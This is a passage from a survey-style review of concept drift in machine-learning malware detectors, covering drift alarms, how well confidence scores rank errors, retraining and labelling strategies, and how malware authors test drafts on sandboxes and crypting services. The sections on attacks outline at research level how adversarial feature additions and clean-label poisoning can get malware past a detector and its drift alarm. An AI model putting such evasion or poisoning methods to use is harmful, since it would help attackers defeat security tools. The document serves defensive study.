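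Simpler statistical tests could also monitor batches. Alharbi and Syed plan to use standard tests to check whether each week's features and scores have the same distribution as those from a period before testing began. They will count how many weeks each alarm takes to go off after a real drop in performance, and compare this with an alarm that waits for labels. These tests can detect a change in the data, but Alam and colleagues found that drift and loss of performance do not always occur together.

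### Unfamiliar files and misclassified files

A drift alarm flags unfamiliar files, but what an operator needs to find is mistakes. The two overlap only partly:

| | Detector's verdict is right | Detector's verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **File flagged as drifted** | An analyst spends time confirming it | An analyst can correct it |
| **File not flagged** | Nothing needs to be done | The mistake goes unnoticed |

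Many drifted files are still classified correctly. In July 2020, for example, the Windows detector that Saul and colleagues tested on BODMAS caught over 92% of malware from new families. An alarm that flagged all of this malware would have corrected a mistake in fewer than one case in ten. Labels for new families can still be useful in training, but they would have done little to reduce that month's errors.

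Mistakes on files that seem familiar are more dangerous, because lowering the alarm's threshold may only add correct verdicts to the queue. To show how common these mistakes are, a study has to report how many of the detector's errors were among the flagged files, as well as how many drifted files the alarm found.

### Does confidence still rank the errors?

Herzog and colleagues built a framework called AURORA to measure this and applied it to the ten Android detectors from the 30-month test described earlier. Some detectors had more than one confidence score, and the group added four versions of Transcendent, for a total of 16 scores.

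AURORA's main measure ranks each month's files from most to least confident. It calculates the error rate among the top file, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these rates. It then subtracts the average for a perfect ranking, which puts every error last. If a detector makes one mistake on four files and that mistake is ranked third, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. A perfect ranking gives 0.063, so the excess is 0.083. If the mistake is ranked first, the excess is 0.458. The measure therefore penalises confident mistakes most. The table below shows the excess multiplied by 100.

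The table also gives the share of errors found among the 400 files with the least confident scores each month, and the change in F1 on the remaining files when the system rejects about 400 a month. The last column gives the chance that a wrong verdict gets a less confident score than a right one, averaged over the first and last six months.

| Score | Excess error (lower is better) | Errors among the 400 | Change in F1, points | First to last six months |
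|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, own confidence | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72 to 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (majority vote) | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71 to 0.61 |
| HCC, own confidence | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62 to 0.48 |
| CADE, own confidence | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| CADE, distance | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56 to 0.51 |
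| Random order | | 11.7% | | 0.50 |

All 16 scores found more errors than a random selection would, but the best, from a detector called DRMD, found only 30.6% of them. In a month with 3,400 apps and 8% of verdicts wrong, which is roughly typical of this test, that score would find about 84 of 275 errors. Analysts would also review 316 correct verdicts, and 191 errors would remain among the apps they didn't review.

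The simple scores ranked errors at least as well as the elaborate ones, and DeepDrebin's own confidence ranked them best. The comparison is cleaner for HCC and CADE, because the same verdicts were ranked by both the detector's ordinary confidence and its specialised drift score. Ordinary confidence did better in both cases. CADE's distance was especially misleading. Among the 1% of files that it rated most typical, 16.8% of verdicts were wrong, about twice the average. CADE relies on mistakes lying far from the class centres, but here they were concentrated among files at normal distances.

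Results on older datasets are more mixed. Transcendent had the best ranking on AndroZoo and sometimes on its own dataset, though Herzog and colleagues tested only five methods there.

The elaborate scores did better on one measure, F1 on the files that remained after rejection. Rejecting files by Transcendent, the pseudo-loss or CADE's distance raised it, while rejecting them by ordinary confidence usually lowered it. This is partly because of how F1 is calculated. Suppose a detector has caught 100 malicious files, missed 100 and raised 100 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50. Rejecting 20 of the false alarms and 20 of the correct detections removes 20 mistakes, but F1 falls to 0.47. Rejecting 10 of the missed files and 30 correctly classified harmless files removes only 10 mistakes, but F1 rises to 0.51. A gain in F1 after rejection therefore does not by itself show that a score is good at finding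 errors.

Thirteen of the 16 scores also became worse over time at separating wrong verdicts from right ones, and HCC's pseudo-loss ended slightly worse than chance. A score can get worse even while the detector improves. With 50 labels a month on AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month, but the chance that a wrong verdict got a less confident score than a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

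The number of flagged files was also hard to control. Herzog and colleagues reset each threshold every month, using the previous six months of scores, to flag 400 files. That target averaged 11.7% of files, but the actual share ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the score. With the worst score, a fixed team of analysts would have about twice the planned work. Most scores flagged too few files, partly because fewer apps arrived each month.

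Because so many mistakes go unflagged, it makes sense for analysts to spend some of their time checking a random sample of the files the system accepted. If 8% of the verdicts are wrong, a sample of 100 files will contain about eight mistakes, and the estimated error rate will have a standard error of nearly three percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on the detector's confidence being right. Measuring missed malware takes a larger sample, because most accepted files are harmless.

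### Attacks on the drift alarm

All of these tests used malware whose authors were not trying to fool the drift alarm. Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested attackers who do try to fool it. In their setup, the defender has a neural network that labels files and a drift alarm, either CADE or Transcendent, that sends the most unfamiliar files to an analyst. In most experiments the analyst can review 500 files a month. An attack succeeds only if the network labels the malware as goodware and the alarm ranks it as less unfamiliar than the files sent to the analyst.

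The attacker uses 10% of the defender's training data to build a substitute model. The attacker then looks for a single set of feature changes that makes the substitute classify malware in general as harmless, and applies it to every sample. The attacker can add to a file but not remove anything from it. On BODMAS, the Windows dataset, only 17 of the 2,381 features could be changed without breaking the program. On the Android data, Yang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add any feature, and allowed up to 500 additions. They changed lists of features rather than working programs, so the Android attack may be harder in practice.

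The labelling network alone was easy to fool. When the attacker's substitute model was the same kind of network, 78% of the Windows malware passed as goodware after the smallest changes, and all of it passed after the largest. On Android, 72% passed with 50 added features and 99% with 500.

CADE still flagged some of the samples that the network misclassified as goodware. As the changes grew, more samples passed as goodware, but beyond a certain size fewer got past both the network and CADE. The large changes produced combinations of features that were absent from CADE's training data, so the files landed farther from the goodware centre and were queued for an analyst. An attacker facing CADE therefore has to keep the changes moderate.

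Transcendent was easier to fool at the same time as the network. Yang and colleagues used distance from a boundary as its nonconformity measure, so malware pushed deep into the goodware side looked like typical goodware, just as file C looked like typical malware. The attack worked best when Transcendent measured this distance with the same network that labelled the files. In that set-up, changes that produce a wrong verdict also tend to make it look trustworthy. A drift alarm is probably safer if it uses a separately trained model.

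Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. If a defender retrains on the most unfamiliar files, an attacker can get files into the training set by submitting unusual ones. The attacker added a fixed pattern of features to harmless programs. The analyst correctly labelled them as goodware, so the retrained network learned to treat the pattern as a sign of goodware, and the attacker could then add it to malware. On BODMAS, 100 of the harmless programs, well under 1% of the training data, were enough to get all the malware with the pattern past the network.

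Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against the network and alarm together. Yang and colleagues think this happens because the space near the goodware centre fills up, so CADE's autoencoder places files with the pattern further away. Their measurements only partly support this. With a small autoencoder on BODMAS, the average distance of malware with the pattern from the goodware centre doubled in one set-up as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, it fell slightly. They also assumed the worst case, in which every file added in retraining came from the attacker.

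CADE may not resist a better attack as well. Yang and colleagues designed each set of changes to fool a substitute for either the labelling network or CADE's autoencoder, but never both. An attacker who targeted both could look for changes that make malware pass as goodware without making it look unusual, and would probably get more of it through.

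## Deciding when to retrain and what to label

Operators usually respond to drift by retraining the detector on newer files. They have to decide when to retrain, which new files analysts should label, and how to combine those files with the old training data.

### How far old detectors fall behind

Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, measured how much detection performance an operator loses by keeping an old detector. They trained new detectors at regular intervals and tested each one on every later period. On the 2018 edition of EMBER, where each detector learned from three months of Windows files, the oldest detector's recall was often as much as 15 percentage points below the newest one's.

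Most of the group worked at the antivirus company Avast, and their other dataset held about 3.7 million Windows files that reached Avast between July and December 2019. Here they trained a new detector every week on the previous four weeks of files, with a threshold meant to flag only 0.1% of goodware. In October, the recall of detectors trained in July and early August dropped to between 0.60 and 0.75, while detectors trained in September stayed above 0.95. This is a faster decline than in most of the Windows tests described earlier, perhaps because the threshold was so strict. It was also uneven, and even old detectors were back above 0.8 in one week of late November. (The weekly schedule was part of the experiment and doesn't show how often Avast updates its products.)

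Bošanský and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any remedy for drift with a regularly retrained detector, since operators already have that option. To find out how much a remedy could add, they also trained a detector on some files from the test period itself, which no operator could do. On EMBER, this detector's recall was higher than that of a detector simply retrained each month, by about 5 points in the first months and over 12 points in October. The gap was much smaller on the Avast data, so there seems to be little that a cleverer method could add to weekly retraining with plenty of labels.

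The group's remedy was to add artificial malware to the training data, made with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another classifies samples as real or artificial. These networks learned how malware families had changed in the past and applied similar changes to current samples. On the Avast data, this improved recall by up to 10% over plain retraining in some cases. However, the test covered only the 21 families that had changed most and used 100 of the 2,381 features.

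### Fixed schedules and alarms

Retraining on a fixed schedule is easy to plan, but it may be too slow for a sudden change and wasteful when little has changed. The alternative is to retrain when an alarm goes off. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023), using three older Android detectors: Drebin, DroidDet and MaMaDroid. They trained the detectors on 2,400 apps from 2012 and tested them on the 28 quarters from 2013 to 2019.

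Their alarm was the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up drops in performance. They measured performance as *A*, the average of recall and the share of goodware that the detector correctly passes. After quarter *n*, the running total is

*C*(*n*) = min(0, *C*(*n* − 1) + *A*(*n*) − average of all earlier *A*),

and the alarm goes off when the total falls below −0.02. Suppose *A* is 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 in four successive quarters. The total is 0 after the second quarter, −0.01 after the third and about −0.027 after the fourth, so the operator retrains the detector and the calculation starts again.

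Quarterly retraining improved performance by 15% for DroidDet, 16% for MaMaDroid and 23% for Drebin compared with never retraining. Retraining only when the alarm went off reduced the number of retrainings from 28 to seven or eight, and performance was on average 2.3% lower than with the quarterly schedule.

The alarm mainly saves computing. An operator needs true labels for the quarter's apps, or at least for a random sample of them, to calculate *A*, so much of the labelling work remains. Small samples also make the alarm unreliable. Each quarter of this test had 30 malicious apps and 300 harmless ones. If recall is 0.8 and the detector passes 90% of the harmless apps, *A* has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, about twice the total drop that sets off the alarm, so chance may have triggered some of the retrainings.

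Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested alarms that use files' features instead of the model's mistakes. They sorted each of five large Android malware families by date and divided it into batches of 50 samples. The first alarm was the clustering method that Mishra and Stamp used. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, tests statistically whether two batches come from the same distribution. The third, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around one batch and checks whether a different share of the next batch falls outside it. The table gives the results for a small neural network, with each alarm at a middle setting.

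| When the model was retrained | Average accuracy | Retrainings per 100 batches (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | 0 |
| Mean discrepancy alarm | 0.938 | 31 |
| Clustering alarm | 0.948 | 42 |
| One-class alarm | 0.949 | 35 |
| Every batch | 0.967 | 100 |

Retraining only when an alarm fired kept 80% to 87% of the benefit of constant retraining, with fewer than half the retrainings. But the models only had to tell one malware family from another, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms on goodware. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the models on the test files, and they describe the results as an upper bound on performance. Like Mishra and Stamp, they didn't compare alarm-triggered retraining with the same number of evenly spaced retrainings.

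A fixed schedule therefore seems the safer default, with an alarm to trigger extra updates in between. An unnecessary retraining takes some computing and testing, but if an alarm fails to go off, an old detector can stay in use for months.

### What a label budget buys

Analysts can label only a small share of new files, and active learning tries to pick the most useful ones. The most common method is uncertainty sampling. If *f*(*x*) is the detector's score for a file, from 0 for goodware to 1 for malware, its uncertainty is

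1 − max(*f*(*x*), 1 − *f*(*x*)).

Files with scores of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10 have uncertainties of 0.03, 0.45 and 0.10, so an analyst would label the file that scored 0.55 first. Labeling files near the boundary between malware and goodware should do the most to correct that boundary.

Kan and colleagues tried several label budgets in their four-year Android test. Each month they labelled the most uncertain apps, added them to the training set and retrained. The table converts their totals into monthly workloads, using an estimate of 80 samples a day for an average company.

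| Share labelled | Labels over 48 months | Labels a month | Working days a month | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 42 | 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 209 | 2.6 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 419 | 5.2 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 1,049 | 13 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| All | 201,490 | 4,198 | 52 | 0.794 | 0.819 |

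For Drebin, labelling 1% of the apps brought 46% of the gain from labelling all of them, and labelling 25% brought 90%. Labelling the remaining 151,135 apps added only 0.031 to the AUT. Labelling 1% would take the average company half a day a month, while labelling everything would take about 52 working days a month, so full labelling is useful only as a benchmark.

Small labelling budgets look better in short tests than in long ones. Over the first 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.808 whether analysts labelled 10% of the apps or all of them. Over 48 months, its AUT was 0.705 with 10% labelled and 0.794 with all of them labelled.

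These percentages don't apply directly to a large antivirus vendor. The test had about 4,200 apps a month, but Chen and colleagues note that a vendor can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day. Labeling one percent of 300,000 daily samples would mean 3,000 labels a day. The table also has no row for apps picked at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing uncertain apps and how much from having recent labels.

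### Choosing files by their neighbours

HCC, the contrastive detector, selects the files with the highest pseudo-loss. The calculation has four steps:

1. The encoder gives the new app a position, and the system finds its nearest neighbours in the training data.
2. The system provisionally accepts the detector's own verdict on the app.
3. It adds a penalty for neighbours with the same label that are more than *m* away, and another for neighbours with the opposite label that are less than 2*m* away. These are the distances that HCC's training aims for.
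4. It adds a weighted penalty for low confidence in the verdict.

Suppose *m* is 1 and the detector labels a new app as malware. Its four nearest neighbours are two malicious apps, at distances of 0.6 and 1.4, and two harmless ones, at 0.8 and 1.2. The malicious neighbours give penalties of 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. The harmless ones should be at least 2 away, so they give penalties of 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1.0. The total before the confidence penalty is 1.2. An app whose neighbours were all malware within a distance of 1 would score 0, and analysts could skip it.

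Chen and colleagues compared HCC with a linear support vector machine (SVM) that used uncertainty sampling. They updated both monthly and tested them on the next month's apps. The table shows the average F1 on APIGraph, which covers 2012 to 2018, and on a set of AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021.

| Labels a month | HCC, APIGraph | SVM, APIGraph | HCC, AndroZoo | SVM, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
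| 50 | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.634 |
| 100 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.801 | 0.683 |
| 200 | 0.927 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.702 |
| 400 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.741 |

The group reports that HCC cut labelling on APIGraph by a factor of eight, reaching an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month when the best earlier method needed 400. The improvement is less dramatic than that factor suggests, because the SVM already scored 0.877 with 50 labels and extra labels barely helped it. HCC's lead on the AndroZoo apps is more impressive.

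Most of the improvement on APIGraph came from the detector rather than from how it selected files to label. With 200 labels a month, the SVM scored 0.885, HCC with ordinary uncertainty sampling scored 0.915, and HCC with the pseudo-loss scored 0.927.

Duplicate apps may have raised the AndroZoo scores. When Alam and colleagues removed duplicates from the dataset, 23,636 of the 45,489 apps from 2019 remained. On the deduplicated dataset, an ordinary neural network retrained on every true label had an F1 of 0.746, lower than the 0.799 HCC reached on the original dataset with 50 labels a month. The networks were different, so duplicates may explain only part of the gap.

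A case from June 2014 shows how uncertainty sampling can fail. Both HCC and the SVM missed every sample of the ransomware family Mecor, which made up 47% of the missed malware. HCC's F1 fell to 0.83 and the SVM's to 0.79. The pseudo-loss selected Mecor samples for labelling that month, and HCC's F1 was back at 0.94 by July. Uncertainty sampling selected none, and the SVM's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. The SVM probably classified Mecor as benign with high confidence, and uncertainty sampling doesn't select high-confidence mistakes for labelling.

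In the later test by Herzog and colleagues, however, the pseudo-loss was worse than HCC's ordinary confidence at finding HCC's errors. Labelling some randomly chosen files each month is a low-effort safeguard with either method, because it gives analysts at least a chance of seeing a family like Mecor.

Choosing the highest-scoring files can also waste labels on near-copies of one app. Molina-Coronado and colleagues avoided this by grouping apps that call Android's system functions with similar frequency. An analyst labels one app from each of the most isolated groups, and the rest of the group gets the same label. Only 0.05% of samples were mislabelled. With labels for 15% of new apps, average performance across their three detectors was 0.78 with either grouping or HCC's selection method, 0.76 with uncertainty sampling and 0.71 with CADE's distance. Labelling every new app gave 0.80. These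 differences are small for a test with 30 malicious apps per quarter, but the results suggest that a simple method can do nearly as well as an elaborate one.

### Combining new and old training data

Once the new labels arrive, the operator can train a model from scratch or continue training the existing one (called fine-tuning or a warm start). Fine-tuning worked better for Chen and colleagues, because a month's labels made up less than 1% of the training set and had little influence on a model trained from scratch. An existing model has already learned the old apps and makes larger errors on the new ones, so further training mainly fits it to the new ones.

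This advantage was not consistent. When the group tested both approaches on an improved version of CADE, with four label budgets and two datasets, fine-tuning had the higher F1 in five of the eight comparisons. But with 400 labels a month on the AndroZoo apps, training from scratch scored 0.779 and fine-tuning 0.680, so it makes sense to try both on past data. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a model's other settings in a similar way, by simulating several months of updates instead of using a single validation set.

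Fine-tuning a neural network on new files alone can make it lose what it learned about older malware, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model trained from scratch can also miss older malware if the operator has discarded the old files. This matters because old families keep circulating for years.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested how much past data a detector needs. Training only on the latest 1,000 apps, about nine months' worth, gave an average performance of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full history. With only the latest 100 apps, it fell to 0.70. A moderately long window therefore performed almost as well on average as the full history, although a detector could stop recognizing a rare family without much change in the average.

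The standard protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes stored old samples into each update. HCC keeps every labelled app in its training set, but a vendor that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day has to be more selective. One option is to store a few recent samples from each group of similar apps, so that common families don't crowd out rare ones. When Molina-Coronado and colleagues chose training data by group, limited to 70% of new apps, MaMaDroid scored 0.82, compared with 0.74 when trained on everything. Drebin stayed at 0.88 and DroidDet fell from 0.79 to 0.78.

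Operators can check for forgetting by testing each new version on older malware. Kan and colleagues point out that antivirus companies may want such a test, even though it breaks the rule that test files must be newer than training files. Operators should report this score separately, because it doesn't predict performance on future malware.

### Training on the detector's own verdicts

Pseudo-labelling lets a detector adapt while analysts are still working on the true labels. The system treats the detector's most confident verdicts as correct and trains on them. If one of those verdicts is wrong, the updated detector can become more confident in the mistake and repeat it on similar files, which then also enter the training set. Researchers call this self-poisoning. DroidEvolver, an Android detector designed to run without new labels, had looked successful, but its performance collapsed when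 a later study tested it with a realistic share of malware.

ADAPT, the method by Alam and colleagues, tries to limit self-poisoning. Detectors tend to be less confident about malware than about goodware, so a single confidence threshold would admit too little new malware. ADAPT gives each class its own threshold and updates it every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence in that class this month + (1 − λ) × base threshold,

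where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5, the base threshold for malware is 0.90 and the average confidence in malware verdicts has fallen to 0.80. The new threshold is 0.85, so an app with a malware score of 0.87 enters the training set as malware. If the base threshold for goodware is 0.95 and the average confidence is 0.99, the new threshold is 0.97, and an app with a goodware score of 0.96 stays out.

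ADAPT also creates altered copies of the training samples by swapping in feature values from other samples of the same class. It keeps a copy only if the current detector still gives it the original label. Finally, it blends pairs of samples and their labels, which makes the detector's confidence a better indicator of whether its prediction is correct.

The table gives F1 for the model that did best with ADAPT on each dataset. The last column gives F1 for a model retrained with the true label of every file.

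| Dataset | Model | Never updated | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, AndroZoo | XGBoost | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android, APIGraph | Neural network | 0.570 | 0.768 | 0.890 |
| Windows, BODMAS | XGBoost | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows, EMBER | XGBoost | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF | Random forest | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.988 |

On the two Android datasets, ADAPT achieved 52% and 62% of the gain from true labels without any new labelling. On the other three, it matched or slightly outperformed the models given true labels, but there was little room for improvement. Alam and colleagues think the altered and blended samples explain the result on EMBER, since the models given true labels didn't have them.

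Other self-training methods failed in the same tests. An adaptive random forest wrongly flagged 92% of the goodware in EMBER, yet its F1 was still 0.70 because about half of the test files were malware. An improved version of DroidEvolver wrongly flagged 15% of the goodware in BODMAS, compared with 0.3% for an XGBoost model that was never updated. Pseudo-labels work best as a stopgap between updates with real labels, and the operator should check the false-positive rate on trusted goodware before each release.

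### Adapting with few labels and deferring verdicts

Domain adaptation trains a detector on many old labelled files and on new files that are mostly unlabelled. In adversarial domain adaptation (AdvDA), an encoder turns each file into a list of numbers. One network uses these numbers to predict whether the file is malware, and another uses them to predict whether it is old or new. Training adjusts the encoder so that the malware prediction succeeds and the age prediction fails. The encoder then has to drop traits that only separate old files from new ones, so what the detector learned from old labels should work better on new files.

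A few new labels are important because without them AdvDA could match new malware with old goodware. This mistake is more likely if the share of malware has changed or if a new family has no close relative in the old data. Berruz Chungata and colleagues mention a 2025 Windows malware technique with a similar aim. It searches control-flow graphs, which map the possible paths through a program's code, for features that drift doesn't affect.

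Another approach is to train the detector itself to refer files to an analyst. Most systems first classify a file and then apply a separate rule to decide whether an analyst should see it. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) combines the two decisions using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards and penalties. For each app, the network can label it malware, label it goodware or defer to an analyst.

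Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 5 and a deferral costs 0.5. If the network has a probability *p* of being right, a verdict is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average. This is better than deferring only if *p* is above 0.75. A higher penalty for mistakes would make the network defer more often. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

On Android datasets spanning several years, DRMD improved AUT over standard detectors by an average of 10.90 points when it could defer. Most of this improvement didn't depend on deferral, since the average was still 8.66 points when DRMD had to classify every app.

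### When the features need updating

Retraining usually changes the weight a detector gives each feature but not the list of features, and this is often good enough. *Is It Overkill?* found that features missing from the original list caused little of the decline in performance. In the TESSERACT test, monthly retraining on all apps gave Drebin an AUT of 0.79, not far below its cross-validation F1 of 0.85. The existing kinds of features evidently still separated most malware from goodware four years later.

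A detector needs new features when some malware looks the same as goodware in its current ones. Operators can check for this by training a new detector on some labelled files from the latest month and testing it on others from that month, a variation on the upper-bound detector by Bošanský and colleagues. If the new detector catches malware that the deployed one misses, fresher labels are enough. If it misses the same malware despite having similar examples in training, the features are a likely cause, and data from a sandbox or another part of the file may help.

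Changing the features takes a lot of computation, because engineers must also extract the new ones from old files and usually train the model from scratch. Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting Drebin's features from all of AndroZoo would take their servers nearly three years. Operators who may want to change features later should keep the original files, or at least a varied sample of them.

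### Late and wrong labels

Most active-learning experiments are easier than real use. Chen and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing the analyst's labels with antivirus verdicts collected long after the app appeared. A real analyst must label apps without that hindsight. HCC also needs family names, which are even less reliable than these verdicts.

Frequent retraining helps less when labels arrive late. If labels take three months to arrive, even a detector retrained every week has no labeled malware from the last three months to learn from. In the Avast data, a gap of two to three months was enough to lower recall from above 0.95 to between 0.60 and 0.75 in some weeks.

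A reasonable compromise is to train on early verdicts and correct them later. The operator rescans the files after a month or more, fixes the stored labels and uses the corrected set for the next update. A model retrained from scratch then no longer learns from the wrong labels, though a fine-tuned model may still be affected by them.

### Poisoned updates

The poisoning attack by Yang and colleagues in the previous section is clean-label, meaning the poisoned samples are labelled correctly, so rechecking the labels doesn't help against it. Chen and colleagues warn that HCC is exposed to the same kind of attack, since an attacker could design apps with a high pseudo-loss so that HCC selects them for labelling.

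According to Chen and colleagues, defending active learning against poisoning is an open problem. Some precautions would at least make an attack harder. An operator can limit how many training files come from one submitter or one group of similar files, and randomly choose some of the files to label. Keeping earlier versions of the detector and the training set also lets the operator undo a bad update. None of this would reliably stop an attacker who spreads a small number of files across many accounts.

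### New false alarms

An update that catches more malware can still be unwelcome if it also raises more false alarms. On APIGraph, ADAPT cut the share of malware that XGBoost missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, but raised the false-positive rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. In a set of 10,000 apps, 1,000 of them malicious, it would catch 205 more malicious apps and raise 116 more false alarms.

A retrained detector can block harmless programs that the old one allowed, even if the overall false-positive rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new detectors each flag 90 of 9,000 harmless programs, but only 60 programs are on both lists. The update then blocks 30 programs that worked the day before, while the false-positive rate stays at 1%.

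Resetting the threshold after each retraining usually keeps the false-positive rate close to its target, but not always. Bošanský and colleagues set every new detector's threshold on recent files, and the false-positive rate in the following period was usually slightly above the target. In the week of 21 October 2019, it was much higher for every training method they tried, so the cause was probably a change in the incoming files.

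Before releasing an update, an operator can run the old and new detectors side by side on current files and have analysts check where they disagree. Widely used programs deserve the most attention because one mistake affects many people. If the new detector flags too many of these programs, the operator can raise its threshold or keep using the old detector while analysts label them for another round of training.

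## How real malware authors adapt to detectors

An updated detector keeps its advantage only until malware authors find a way to evade it. How long that takes depends on what they can learn about the detector and how much effort they will spend. Most public evidence of how they adapt comes from programs they uploaded to online services, from police seizures and from malware that antivirus products missed.

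### Drafts uploaded to a public sandbox

Saul and colleagues state that malware authors test drafts on public scanners and rework them until nothing detects them, citing *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015). That study supports only part of the claim. It shows malware authors testing their programs on Anubis, a public sandbox, rather than on an antivirus scanner, and it did not follow any author until the malware became undetectable.

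Anubis received about 32 million files between 2006 and 2013. To find authors' drafts among them, Graziano and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. They discarded bulk uploads from companies and researchers, files that Symantec or VirusTotal already knew, and packed files, whose code would have been hard to check by hand. This left 121,856 files.
2. They grouped files that were more than 70% similar and arrived within a week of each other, which gave 5,972 groups.
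3. An expert labelled 157 groups by hand, and the team trained a classifier on them to recognise one author's successive drafts. Useful clues included how recently the author had compiled a program and whether it connected back to the network it came from.

The classifier flagged 3,038 groups as probable malware development. Antivirus engines later identified malware in 1,474 of them, mostly trojans. Many of the other groups contained probes, small programs that only gather information about the sandbox. The team checked 20 flagged groups at random and found no mistakes. The count probably leaves out many authors, because a third of the programs remaining before the final filter were packed, and an author who uploaded only one version would not be counted.

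One author uploaded three versions of a trojan within 15 minutes. The first ran until the sandbox's time limit. The second, uploaded six and a half minutes later, had a new check for the sandbox and stopped after five seconds. The third only adjusted the check. The author needed only a few minutes to hide the trojan's behaviour from one particular sandbox, although behaviour may be harder to disguise than static features.

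Changes meant to evade detection can also make it more likely. Another malware author uploaded four versions of a program and then placed the fourth inside a different program, all within a few hours. None of VirusTotal's engines flagged the first four files, but 37 of 50 flagged the combined file. Those verdicts came from later scans, so the author may never have seen them.

Many of the malware authors were probably not very skilled. In over 1,800 groups of files, the program connected back to the uploader's own network, as if the author were checking that stolen data would arrive. Most of these groups contained files made with known trojan builders, tools that assemble malware from a menu of options.

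Malware took much longer to turn up on victims' computers than authors took to revise it. Symantec's antivirus detected 228 files from the malicious groups on its customers' machines, on average 135 days after their upload to Anubis. That delay is a poor estimate of how long a new version stays undetected, because it includes the time the author waited before releasing the malware, the time it took to spread and the time Symantec took to recognise it.

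Graziano and colleagues also found that someone had uploaded files from 12 well-known targeted attacks to Anubis between one month (Stuxnet) and 44 months (Regin) before the attacks were publicly exposed. In a later post for Cisco, Graziano explained that security companies usually detect such threats within hours but take longer to link the files to the right campaign, so these gaps don't show years of successful evasion. The files were already circulating when they were uploaded, so they don't show the attackers testing drafts either.

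### Private checking and repacking services

Heise online's *Operation Endgame* points out that VirusTotal keeps every file it receives, which is a drawback for criminals who want to test malware on a public service. They can instead pay for the discretion of a private counter-antivirus service, which runs a file through many antivirus products and tells the customer which ones detect it.

AVCheck was one of the largest counter-antivirus services, according to the Netherlands Police in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck and related sites on 27 May 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas confirmed the seizure of four domains and their server in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. Undercover investigators had bought services from the sites to confirm that the services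 were meant for crime.

The related sites sold repacking, which criminals call crypting. The service encrypts or otherwise disguises an existing program to make it harder for antivirus products to detect. A customer can then check the new version and pay for another round if too many engines still flag it, and neither step requires knowledge of machine learning.

The court filings give some idea of how common this testing is. *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, from The Record, reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. The FBI linked one of them, Cryptor.biz, to the ransomware group Ryuk and to at least 37 other investigations. Crypting services advertise widely on criminal forums and charge between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wants, so even small-time criminals can afford to test malware before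 releasing it.

The Dutch police say that suspects in Operation Endgame, a wider campaign against malware services, commonly used services like AVCheck. Neither police announcement reports how often repacked files got past the engines or how long they stayed undetected. The Dutch police also say their investigation gathered key evidence on AVCheck's users and administrators over several years. In January 2026, Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a 33-year-old man suspected of running it, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). The U.S. attorney described the result as one less provider, and other services could take over its customers.

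Malware authors can use a checking service to see whether commercial antivirus products flag a file, but not whether a company's private detector would. This gives the private detector some protection, though the protection may be weak if the detector was trained on the same products' verdicts and uses similar features.

### Malware that no engine caught at first

EMBER2024 offers a partial test of this because it includes 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first. The detectors that Joyce and colleagues trained did much worse on these files than on ordinary malware. Each row of the table gives the PR AUC (1 is perfect) of a detector for one file format, except the last row, which is for a single detector trained on all formats.

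| Format | Initially undetected files | Malware in this test | Score on ordinary test | Score on undetected files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows | 3,225 | 1.8% | 0.999 | 0.66 |
| 64-bit Windows | 814 | 1.3% | 0.999 | 0.47 |
| .NET (Windows) | 805 | 2.6% | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| Android | 256 | 1.1% | 0.988 | 0.24 |
| Linux | 386 | 11% | 0.993 | 0.60 |
| PDF | 805 | 12% | 0.993 | 0.78 |
| All formats | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.997 | 0.57 |

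(The published counts for the six formats add up to 6,291, slightly less than the total.)

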